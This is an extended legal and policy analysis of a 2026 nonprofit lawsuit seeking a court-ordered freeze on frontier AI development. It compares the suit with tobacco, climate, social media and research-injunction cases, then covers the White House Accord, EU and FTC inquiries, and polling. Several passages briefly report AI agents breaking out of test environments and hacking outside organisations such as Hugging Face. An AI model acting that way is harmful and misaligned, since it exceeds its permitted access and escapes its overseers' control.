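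The comparison is imperfect because the distributors acted on specific terms, while the AI companies mostly expressed support for an idea. Amodei had also written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman was less careful in his reply, writing that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work, though he could have meant safety work that each company does alone.

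If the subscribers prove an agreement to slow down, the companies could be in serious legal trouble. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without weighing them, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause could fall into that category. Safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

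Felstead also points out that a pause works better if companies make firm commitments, check on each other and penalise anyone who cheats, but those same features help to prove an illegal agreement. A company that independently decides to pause runs little antitrust risk.

The possible damages are large because private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that the slowdown made each subscription worth 10% less. The loss would be $20 million a month, and the companies would owe $60 million for each month of the slowdown. The subscribers would still have to prove that progress had slowed because of an agreement, which will be difficult if their subscriptions keep getting better.

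In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dispute that antitrust law is the real obstacle and call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

### Whether a court-ordered freeze would avoid the antitrust problem

A court-ordered freeze would almost certainly comply with antitrust law, provided that the judge imposed it and the companies only obeyed. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that Berkeley's rent controls were illegal price-fixing. The US Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the controls and the landlords had not agreed on anything. Felstead makes the same point about a law requiring developers to stop at set capability levels, and it should apply equally to an injunction after a contested case.

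A negotiated freeze would be riskier. If the five companies met, agreed on a capability limit that suited them and asked the judge to approve it as a settlement, subscribers could argue that the deal was a conspiracy despite the judge's approval. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that settling a lawsuit does not automatically protect competitors from antitrust law. In that case, a drug maker had allegedly paid rivals to keep cheaper versions of its product off the market. The companies would be safer if each dealt with the nonprofits separately and the judge set any common limit after hearing evidence.

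The companies would also have to avoid agreeing to do more than the order required. A company could stop training a larger model because the judge forbade it, but it could not safely agree with the others to delay cheaper models that the order allowed.

Antitrust law therefore strengthens the nonprofits' argument that the companies need an outside authority to slow them down. But that authority could be Congress, and a judge might see the companies' difficulty in slowing down on their own as a reason to leave the matter to legislators.

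### What a state attorney general can do that a nonprofit cannot

An attorney general can investigate a company before suing it. On 4 August, ten weeks before Iowa sued, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face attack. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents and answers. Alabama issued it under a state statute without first filing a lawsuit. A nonprofit can also write letters, but it cannot compel a company to hand over records until it has sued.

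Florida's complaint rests on the attorney general's authority to enforce the law "in the public interest", so Florida avoids the disputes over lost property and special injury that the nonprofits face. In California, the state doesn't have to post a bond to get a preliminary injunction, and the anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply to enforcement actions brought in the name of the people of California. A state's case is also harder to move to federal court, because a state doesn't count as a citizen under the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states.

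Civil penalties give an attorney general more bargaining power than the nonprofits, which have no penalties to give up in a settlement. At California's rate of $2,500 per violation, a court that counted 400,000 violations could impose up to $1 billion. A company facing that sum might settle by accepting outside audits or limits on its agents, even if the state would have struggled to win those terms at trial.

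An attorney general can also settle on behalf of the state, while the nonprofits can generally give up only their own claims. If the nonprofits settled with Anthropic, another group that had lost staff time could still sue over the same models.

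## Comparison with tobacco, climate and social media litigation

Americans have sued tobacco, oil and social media companies for years to try to change whole industries, with very uneven results. Tobacco is the most encouraging precedent for the nonprofits. One of the important tobacco cases began, like theirs, as a UCL suit in San Francisco Superior Court.

### The Joe Camel case

In 1987 R.J. Reynolds began advertising Camel cigarettes in the United States with a cartoon character called Joe Camel. Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, sued in December 1991 to end the campaign. She could sue on behalf of the general public without having suffered a loss herself, because Proposition 64 did not add that requirement until 2004. She alleged that Camel's share of teenage smokers had risen from 0.5% in 1988 to at least 25% in 1992, and its sales to them from $6 million to $476 million.

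The trial judge ruled against her because a federal law on cigarette labels restricted what states could do about cigarette advertising. The Court of Appeal let her continue on one theory, that the campaign encouraged children to buy cigarettes illegally. California banned cigarette sales to anyone under 18, and the appeal judges thought that advertising to those children was unfair because it went against the policy behind the ban. In *Mangini v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California unanimously held that the federal law did not block this theory. The court did not decide whether the theory was valid under the UCL, because Reynolds had not disputed that.

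Mangini had two advantages that the nonprofits lack. A specific statute banned the sales that she said the campaign encouraged, and the order she wanted would have stopped some advertisements without affecting the cigarettes themselves.

Her lawyers also obtained several million pages of files from Reynolds and its advertising agencies before a trial due in December 1997. *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini*, by two of those lawyers, Coughlin and Janecek (1998), quotes a 1976 forecast stamped "RJR SECRET". Its writers described 14- to 18-year-olds as a growing part of the smoking population and wanted a successful new brand for that market soon. Time's *Smoke Gets in Your Aye* reported that executives were told in a confidential 1980 memo to change their terminology. After that they wrote less often about 14- to 18-year-olds and more about "younger adult smokers",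 a term that had earlier included teenagers.

Reynolds settled in September 1997. It dropped Joe Camel, and it agreed to release the documents and paid $10 million to San Francisco and the other cities and counties that had joined the case. In the settlement, it acknowledged that the suit was "an early, significant and unique driver" of the controversy that led it to end the campaign.

In 2001 the US Supreme Court interpreted the federal labelling law more broadly, and in 2007 the Supreme Court of California accepted in *In re Tobacco Cases II* that its 1994 ruling could no longer stand. By then Joe Camel had been gone for ten years. The nonprofits might also win something through evidence gathering and a settlement, even if their claim would eventually fail on appeal. But Reynolds could give up a cartoon and keep selling Camels, whereas the AI companies would have much more to lose from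 a freeze and much more reason to keep fighting.

### The 1998 tobacco settlement

A few state attorneys general began suing the tobacco companies in 1994, according to Hering (2021), in *Tobacco*. In November 1998 the manufacturers settled with 46 states, including California. They agreed to pay $206 billion and accepted an injunction against targeting minors. Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement* lists the other main terms, including an end to tobacco billboards and cartoon advertising, the closure of three trade groups, and the publication of documents the companies had disclosed in the litigation. By 2021 the states had collected more than $126 billion.

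California later had to go back to court to enforce the settlement, accusing Reynolds of placing large numbers of advertisements in magazines with many young readers between 1999 and 2001. After a trial in 2002, according to the California Attorney General, a San Diego judge found that Reynolds had indirectly targeted minors and imposed a $20 million penalty. The judge also ordered the company to take reasonable measures to make minors' exposure to its advertising significantly lower than that of the young adults it wanted to reach. That order was far from precise, but both sides could measure who read which magazine. A judge enforcing the freeze would have no equally simple way to compare two AI models.

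The settlement left cigarettes on sale, although smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Tobacco companies also kept introducing new products. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Reynolds introduced Camel Crisp in late 2022 in response to a California law against flavoured tobacco. That law came from legislators rather than a judge, and it removed a class of tobacco products from the state's shops, which the litigation had not done.

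The tobacco comparison is discouraging for anyone who wants a court to stop an industry from developing its products. The states could point to an enormous number of deaths, decades of medical research and the companies' own files, and they still settled for money and limits on marketing. The nonprofits could reply that the states didn't need a ban to recover their medical costs, and that smoking, unlike an uncontrollable AI system, does not threaten everyone at once. Both points are fair and explain why the nonprofits want more than the tobacco plaintiffs won, but they don't provide a precedent for it.

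### Climate cases and the limits of a judge's role

Some climate plaintiffs have asked for orders much closer to the freeze. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Elec. Power Co., Inc. v. Connecticut* (2011), the plaintiffs wanted a judge to cap each defendant's carbon dioxide emissions and then lower the cap every year. The plaintiffs included eight states, New York City and nonprofit land trusts, and the defendants were five major electricity companies, according to FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides "Global-Warming Case"*. The plaintiffs argued that the emissions were a public nuisance, relying mainly on federal common law, which federal judges develop case by case.

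The justices ruled against them 8–0. The Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over these emissions, which displaced any nuisance claim under federal common law, even though the agency had not yet set limits for the power stations. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in AEP v. Connecticut*, a note by the law firm Wiley, emphasises the court's discomfort with "district judges issuing ad hoc, case-by-case injunctions". Trial judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technical resources.

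The AI companies can use that reasoning to argue for abstention, but the ruling does not block the nonprofits, because they are suing under state law and the justices left open whether federal law also overrides state-law claims over emissions. The nonprofits could also fairly say that the justices in *American Electric Power* sent people to a regulator, and that no regulator has comparable powers over AI.

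SCOTUSblog's *American Electric Power Co., Inc. v. Connecticut* (2011) notes that the justices split evenly on whether the federal courts had jurisdiction, and that four of them thought at least some of the plaintiffs had standing. So plaintiffs may have standing even when a harm is global and has many contributors, although the plaintiffs in that case included states.

*Juliana v. United States* is more troubling for the nonprofits. In 2015, twenty-one young people sued the federal government, seeking a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The appeal judges accepted that the plaintiffs had suffered concrete injuries and that the government's conduct had helped to cause them, but two of the three ordered the case dismissed (Justia, 2020). The majority held that a federal court could not "order, design, supervise, or implement" such a plan, because it would require many complex policy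 decisions that belonged to the other branches of government (Ninth Circuit, 2020).

The nonprofits want a judge to order five companies to stop frontier AI development, which sounds much simpler than writing a national energy or AI policy. *Juliana* also concerned the limits on federal courts, which do not bind a state judge in San Francisco. But a judge who had to decide what counted as "more capable" would face much the same worry as the judges in *Juliana*.

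### The Boulder case at the Supreme Court

Local governments have since sued for damages instead of emission cuts. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor under state law, including nuisance and trespass, over local harm from climate change. The case has not reached trial, and on 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard argument on whether it can continue. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) says the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect the oil industry from such suits.

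The oil companies argue that the Constitution's structure and the Clean Air Act each prevent a state from applying its own law to pollution from beyond its borders. The Trump administration supports them. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices were sceptical of the constitutional argument. Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm from conduct elsewhere. Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* similarly reports that the justices seemed reluctant to call the suits unconstitutional but also questioned whether they could succeed.

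The court might not answer the question. Both liberal and conservative justices asked whether they could hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Samuel Alito, who owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips, is not taking part, so the other eight could split 4–4. That would leave in place the Colorado decision in Boulder's favour but would not set a national precedent. No ruling had been reported by early December.

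A broad victory for the oil companies would give the AI companies a new argument that one state's judge cannot set the rules for a technology whose effects cross borders. That argument would fit their case poorly, because Boulder is suing mainly over what oil companies did outside Colorado, while most of the AI defendants have their headquarters in California. The oil companies' Clean Air Act argument would not help the AI companies.

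### Social media and the opioid cases

Social media litigation is the most recent of these campaigns, and Meta and Google are defendants in it too. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. In a separate case in federal court in California, a group of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harmed children.

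Meta settled that case on 26 August (Bomey, *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety*, 2026). It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (Deese, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, 2026) and to change both services (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

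The settlement is a good precedent for changing how a technology product works, because it shows that a company may accept new design rules across its main services when enough states sue together and a large sum is at stake. But Facebook and Instagram stayed open, and Meta did not have to stop building new products. Bernard and Hendrix observed that the states' suits against OpenAI repeat many of the claims that Meta settled. The settlement is therefore probably a better guide to those cases than to the nonprofits'.

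Public nuisance cases can fail on appeal, as one did in Oklahoma's opioid litigation. In 2019 a state judge ordered the drug maker Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards dealing with Oklahoma's opioid epidemic. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021, holding that public nuisance did not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of a lawful product, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them. The judges also thought that legislators should set policy on such a large problem.

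California's courts do not have to follow Oklahoma's opioid ruling, and they took a much broader view of nuisance in the lead-paint case. The AI companies could still cite the ruling to show how far some courts think nuisance law has already stretched. The ruling's reasoning about control would help them against claims over customers' misuse, but not against claims over the July hack, because OpenAI had never sold those agents to anyone.

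### Five points of comparison

| Case | Had the harm happened? | What the defendants knew | Who sued | What they asked for | What they won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mangini* | Yes, children were smoking | Internal research on teenage smokers | One lawyer, later joined by cities and counties | An end to an advertising campaign | The campaign ended; documents and $10 million |
| States against tobacco companies | Yes, on a very large scale | Decades of internal research | State attorneys general | Money and marketing limits | $206 billion and marketing limits |
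| *American Electric Power* | Partly | Published climate science | States, a city and land trusts | Falling caps on emissions | Nothing |
| *Juliana* | Partly | The government's own climate research | 21 young people | A federal plan to cut emissions | Nothing |
| Boulder | Partly | Boulder alleges that they misled the public | A city and a county | Damages | Undecided |
| States against Meta | Yes, according to the states | Internal research on young users | 29 states | Money and design changes | Up to $17.1 billion and design changes |
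| Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson | Yes | The state alleged misleading marketing | Oklahoma | Money to reduce the harm | $465 million, then nothing on appeal |
| The nonprofits' suit | Some intrusions, but no catastrophe | Public warnings and internal test results | Four nonprofits | The freeze and the research ban | Nothing so far |

Most of the plaintiffs who won large sums were governments suing over harm that people could already count. Mangini, a private plaintiff, also succeeded, although she asked for much less. None of these plaintiffs won an order that stopped an industry from making or improving its main product.

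The nonprofits may still be right about the danger. Courts developed these remedies for harms that leave survivors who can sue. Tobacco plaintiffs lost for decades while evidence of illness accumulated, and only then began to win. If the nonprofits are right about extinction, nobody will be left to gather such evidence and bring it to court. This is a serious argument for acting early, but the judge would have to act without the kind of proof that persuaded courts and defendants in the earlier cases.

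Climate litigation is the nearest comparison on this point, since much of the harm has yet to occur. After *American Electric Power* barred federal nuisance claims for emission cuts, local governments turned to state-law suits for the cost of damage. A court can award money for past or foreseeable local costs more easily than it can control a national industry. The nonprofits cannot seek money instead, because the UCL does not allow them damages. A hacking victim who could sue for damages would have little reason to ask for a freeze.

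### Public warnings and secret documents

Tobacco companies publicly denied what their own researchers were telling them. When their internal documents came out, the companies lost credibility with judges, juries and legislators. The leaders of AI companies have warned of the danger publicly, which makes it harder to accuse the companies of hiding it. Releasing an internal warning also puts less pressure on a company whose chief executive has already published the same warning.

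The comparison with tobacco still has some merit. By the 1990s every packet of Camels had a health warning, and the dangers of smoking were widely known. The Reynolds documents mattered because they showed the company's interest in customers too young to buy cigarettes legally. The equivalent in an AI case would be a record of what staff knew about a particular model and what they did next, rather than another executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

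OpenAI has already disclosed one example, the June alarm that its staff did not act on. If the nonprofits found records showing that managers at several companies had repeatedly ignored such alarms to meet release dates, they would have evidence much closer to the tobacco files and a stronger claim for an order requiring the companies to act on alarms. Whether such records exist is unknown, and the public warnings are not evidence that they do.

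### When judges have stopped research

American judges have occasionally halted research or the use of a new technology. In the best-known example, three environmental groups and two individuals, including the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued in 1983 over genetically engineered bacteria that two University of California scientists wanted to spray on crops to protect them from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded much of the country's genetic research, had approved the experiment. It would have been the first release of an engineered organism into the open environment with NIH approval.

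Some scientists in this field had already called in 1974 for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards. The NIH banned deliberate releases in 1976, but two years later allowed its director to make exceptions. Its advisory committee first supported the frost experiment by seven votes to five, then approved it 19–0 after its researchers cut the number of test sites from six to one.

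In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the experiment and barred the NIH from approving any other release. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the first order and threw out the second. The court agreed that the agency had not properly considered what would happen if the bacteria spread, since the committee had devoted a single sentence to it. But it called the ban on all other approvals "overly broad" and left the agency free to approve other experiments if it studied each one properly.

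The nonprofits could draw some encouragement from this case. A congressional report had described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", and many people see advanced AI the same way. The judges did not require proof that the bacteria would probably cause a disaster, because the injury was going ahead without an adequate study. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions in advance. The nonprofits have no similar statute for AI. California's own environmental review law covers projects that a public agency carries out, funds or approves, and no agency has to approve a frontier model.

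The bacteria order also left private companies free to experiment, at least where they did not depend on federal money. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the same foundation and others challenged a federal permit for a release by a private firm, Advanced Genetic Sciences. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the permit, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Monterey County's supervisors, however, imposed a moratorium that forced the firm to move its test, according to *Deliberate Release* (1988), an article in a Harvard law journal. The first approved field test went ahead in 1987, about three years after the original injunction.

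Later cases followed a similar pattern. In 2010 a federal judge stopped federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, because Congress had banned the use of federal money for research that destroys embryos. The order came closer to stopping a whole line of research, though private funding could continue. An appeals court suspended it after 17 days and overturned it in 2011. Also in 2010, the US Supreme Court overturned a trial judge's nationwide ban on planting a genetically engineered alfalfa, which was meant to last while the government studied the crop's environmental effects. The justices thought the judge had gone too far by ruling out even limited planting under conditions.

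Of the earlier cases, the one based on the most similar fear was the least successful. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit ruled on appeal that the remaining plaintiff's speculative fear of future harm did not give him standing, and that an American court could not provide an effective remedy because the American government did not control the collider. The nonprofits have much better evidence and have sued the companies that build the AI systems, but their fear of extinction still depends on a prediction.

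None of these cases supports using a general law such as the UCL to stop private research indefinitely. The bacteria case supports a narrower order that halts one identified experiment until someone has studied a specific danger. A judge could adapt that to AI by stopping a particular training run or test until the company had shown how it would contain the agents. The nonprofits would still have to find a legal duty the company had broken, but they would not have to ask the judge to define "more capable" for a whole industry.

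## Political setting and public reaction

The nonprofits sued nine days after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which the Democrats won back control of Congress, and a week before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters quoted them on why they filed that week. They had a practical reason not to wait. The freeze would limit each company to the best system it had on the day they sued, so a later filing would have raised the limit for any company that finished a better system in the meantime.

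### Congress after the elections

A Democratic Congress makes a federal AI safety statute more likely, but probably not soon. The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. President Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, although the Associated Press reported that he was open to more guardrails. He has also opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

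In September, Dario Amodei warned that agents could take over the internet within a year, and anyone who took that warning seriously had little reason to wait for Congress. But the elections also help the companies. The Associated Press reported that Democrats were stressing the need to regulate AI, so a judge who would rather leave the matter to legislators can now point to some who say they want to act.

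Those legislators want different measures. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for the country to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, as reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Their bill is the closest proposal in Congress to the freeze sought in the lawsuit, but it would need support from many members who have so far asked only for regulation.

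### The White House Accord and self-regulation

The federal government's main response so far is the White House Accord of 29 September. Nvidia and the five companies in this case signed the four-point plan of independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies also agreed to guard against unintended access to systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu of Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

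On 3 December, three weeks after the nonprofits sued, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems in its models |
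| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safeguards it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping its promises |

The nonprofits argue that no industry has a right to "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Under ordinary regulation, an outside body sets the standard, checks whether the company meets it and can punish the company if it doesn't. Under the Accord, each company sets its own internal standards, and the only outsider is an auditor the company hires to check whether it meets them. The deadlines are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. If an auditor reported that a company's test environments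 were insecure, the company could still go on training its next model.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2019 order against Facebook, now Meta, shows what a binding version of the Accord might look like. After an investigation into its handling of users' data, Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and accept an outside assessor whom the FTC could approve or remove. The Accord has a similar committee and an outside auditor, but no agency can remove the auditor or penalise a company for ignoring the findings.

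A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The FTC treats a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, and the fraudulent branch of California's UCL covers similar conduct. A company that falsely told its customers it had hired an independent auditor could be sued. But such a lawsuit would only punish dishonesty, so it wouldn't work against a company that honestly announced weak standards.

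The Accord therefore answers only part of the nonprofits' complaint about self-regulation, but it is more useful to the companies when the judge chooses a remedy. If they meet all the January deadlines, they will have auditors, monitoring teams and written standards to show the judge, probably before any hearing on the freeze, and can argue that a freeze is unnecessary. The nonprofits could reply that earlier promises did not prevent this year's incidents. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that promised President Biden that their systems would undergo internal and external testing before release. That promise would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test, not a released product. The new internal teams could help prevent such attacks if they monitor tests as well as products.

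### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

The FTC was already investigating at least two of the five companies when the nonprofits sued. On 30 September it confirmed that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It did not name the others, so it is not publicly known whether they include Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI business. Two weeks later the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

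The FTC can close an investigation without action, settle or bring a case. Its interest gives the companies another reason to ask the judge to leave the matter to a regulator, though that argument has limits because the FTC enforces general consumer law and cannot license frontier models. The nonprofits may also benefit from the subpoenas, because companies that have already collected their incident records for the FTC would find it harder to argue that producing them again in San Francisco is too much work.

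The European Union has a law specific to AI, the AI Act, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test. The office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The Bot Mutiny article also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

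Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act on them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also require a developer to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. Such an order would be closer to the freeze than anything the FTC can do on its own authority, but it would apply only to a model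 that broke the rules, not to every better model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels was also looking towards a global AI deal after the American elections. Such a deal could bind developers outside a San Francisco judge's jurisdiction, but negotiating it would take far longer than opening an investigation.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They closed that day 17% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, an Associated Press report from that month. Investors would probably not have paid so much if they had expected a judge to stop the company from building better models, but the rise does not show that they had considered the suit and dismissed it. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported any reaction from investors in their first stories on the case.

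The later price movements do not settle the question either. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. No court had ruled in the meantime, so the suit is a poor explanation for swings of that size. A fall in the shares of Google's and Meta's parent companies relative to the market in the hours after the filing would be better evidence, as would a statement from a fund manager who sold because of the case.

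Some people opposed the share sale for their own reasons. Police arrested five people at a protest against the sale days before the nonprofits sued, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

### What Americans have told pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. In the survey, 64% said AI development was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About three-quarters of Democrats said the pace was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

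These worries predate this summer's incidents. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Excluding those who were not sure, 75% said "too quickly", a higher share than AP-NORC found after the attack on Hugging Face. The surveys used different answer options and methods, so the difference is not evidence that people have become calmer. The two polls also don't show that the attack caused a large change in opinion.

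YouGov (2026) found even broader agreement. In its poll, which ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The Republican figure is well above AP-NORC's, possibly because the slowdown had become a bigger political issue by late September, with Trump opposed to it. The wording of the questions could also explain the gap. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

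People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it stopped. Other polls cover government action, which is closer to the freeze. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, gives results for voters in October 2025. The most relevant poll is in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams.

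| Subject of the question | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% of adults |
| The government should ensure that AI stays under human control | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% of adults call this extremely or very important |
| AI companies should prove that their systems are safe before release | Demand Progress, October 2025 | 79% of voters |
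| AI companies need more government oversight, even if progress slows | Demand Progress, October 2025 | 57% of voters |
| The Sanders–Casar bill for a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams, September 2026 | 68% of voters |

All these polls were taken before 12 November, so none could have covered this lawsuit. The 68% is good evidence that many voters like the idea of a pause, although support for a bill can depend heavily on how a pollster describes it. Those voters were also supporting a law that Congress would debate and pass. Some might object if one county judge imposed a pause on five companies, while others might not care who imposed it.

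Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, makes a much stronger claim in the headline on its website, "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". In its April memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the group wrote that voters of both parties support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". That phrase combines two very different policies. Someone who wants safety tests before release supports regulation but would welcome a better model that passed them. In *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI*, the group also wrote that voters had "unanimously" rejected self-regulation, which cannot be literally true of any large group.

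The polls above support the more modest claim that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and want the government to control it. That is still striking agreement about a new technology. It matters more to Congress than to the San Francisco court, because a judge has to decide what the law requires and how large the danger is, and polls are poor evidence on either question.

### Who has responded to the suit

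Few outsiders responded to the suit by name in the early coverage. The Associated Press and Reuters quoted no politician, AI researcher or investor about it in their first stories. The praise came mostly from the plaintiffs, such as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. The most detailed outside criticism came from Hetzscholdt, who preferred audits and tighter controls to a freeze.

Several public figures had already taken positions that suggest how they might respond, although they were not speaking about this case. Sanders is the most likely ally. In September he warned that AI more intelligent than people "could escape our control with catastrophic consequences", and he cited the industry's own warnings to argue that the federal government had to intervene, Common Dreams reported. The nonprofits use the same kind of evidence. But Sanders was arguing for federal action, and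 someone could support his bill without supporting a lawsuit under California's business law.

Trump's worry about China is the most obvious political objection to the freeze, though the public seems to give it less weight than he does. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was highly important for the government to promote competition with China on AI, compared with about 80% who said the same about human control. Republicans cared more about that competition than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

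Some safety advocates prefer legislation, with good reason. A statute could cover every developer in the country, define dangerous capabilities, fund inspectors and set out how a company could resume work. The nonprofits' suit can do none of this for developers outside the case. Its advantage is that four groups could file it without the support of the president or a majority of Congress.

The lawsuit and the effort to pass legislation could also hinder each other. An early defeat in court would let opponents of a pause tell Congress that a judge had already rejected the idea, even if the nonprofits had lost only because they could not prove a loss of money or property. If the suit looked likely to succeed, the companies would have a strong reason to ask Congress for a law that set federal safety rules and overrode state-court orders like the freeze. Advocates of legislation might accept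 that bargain if the rules were strict enough.
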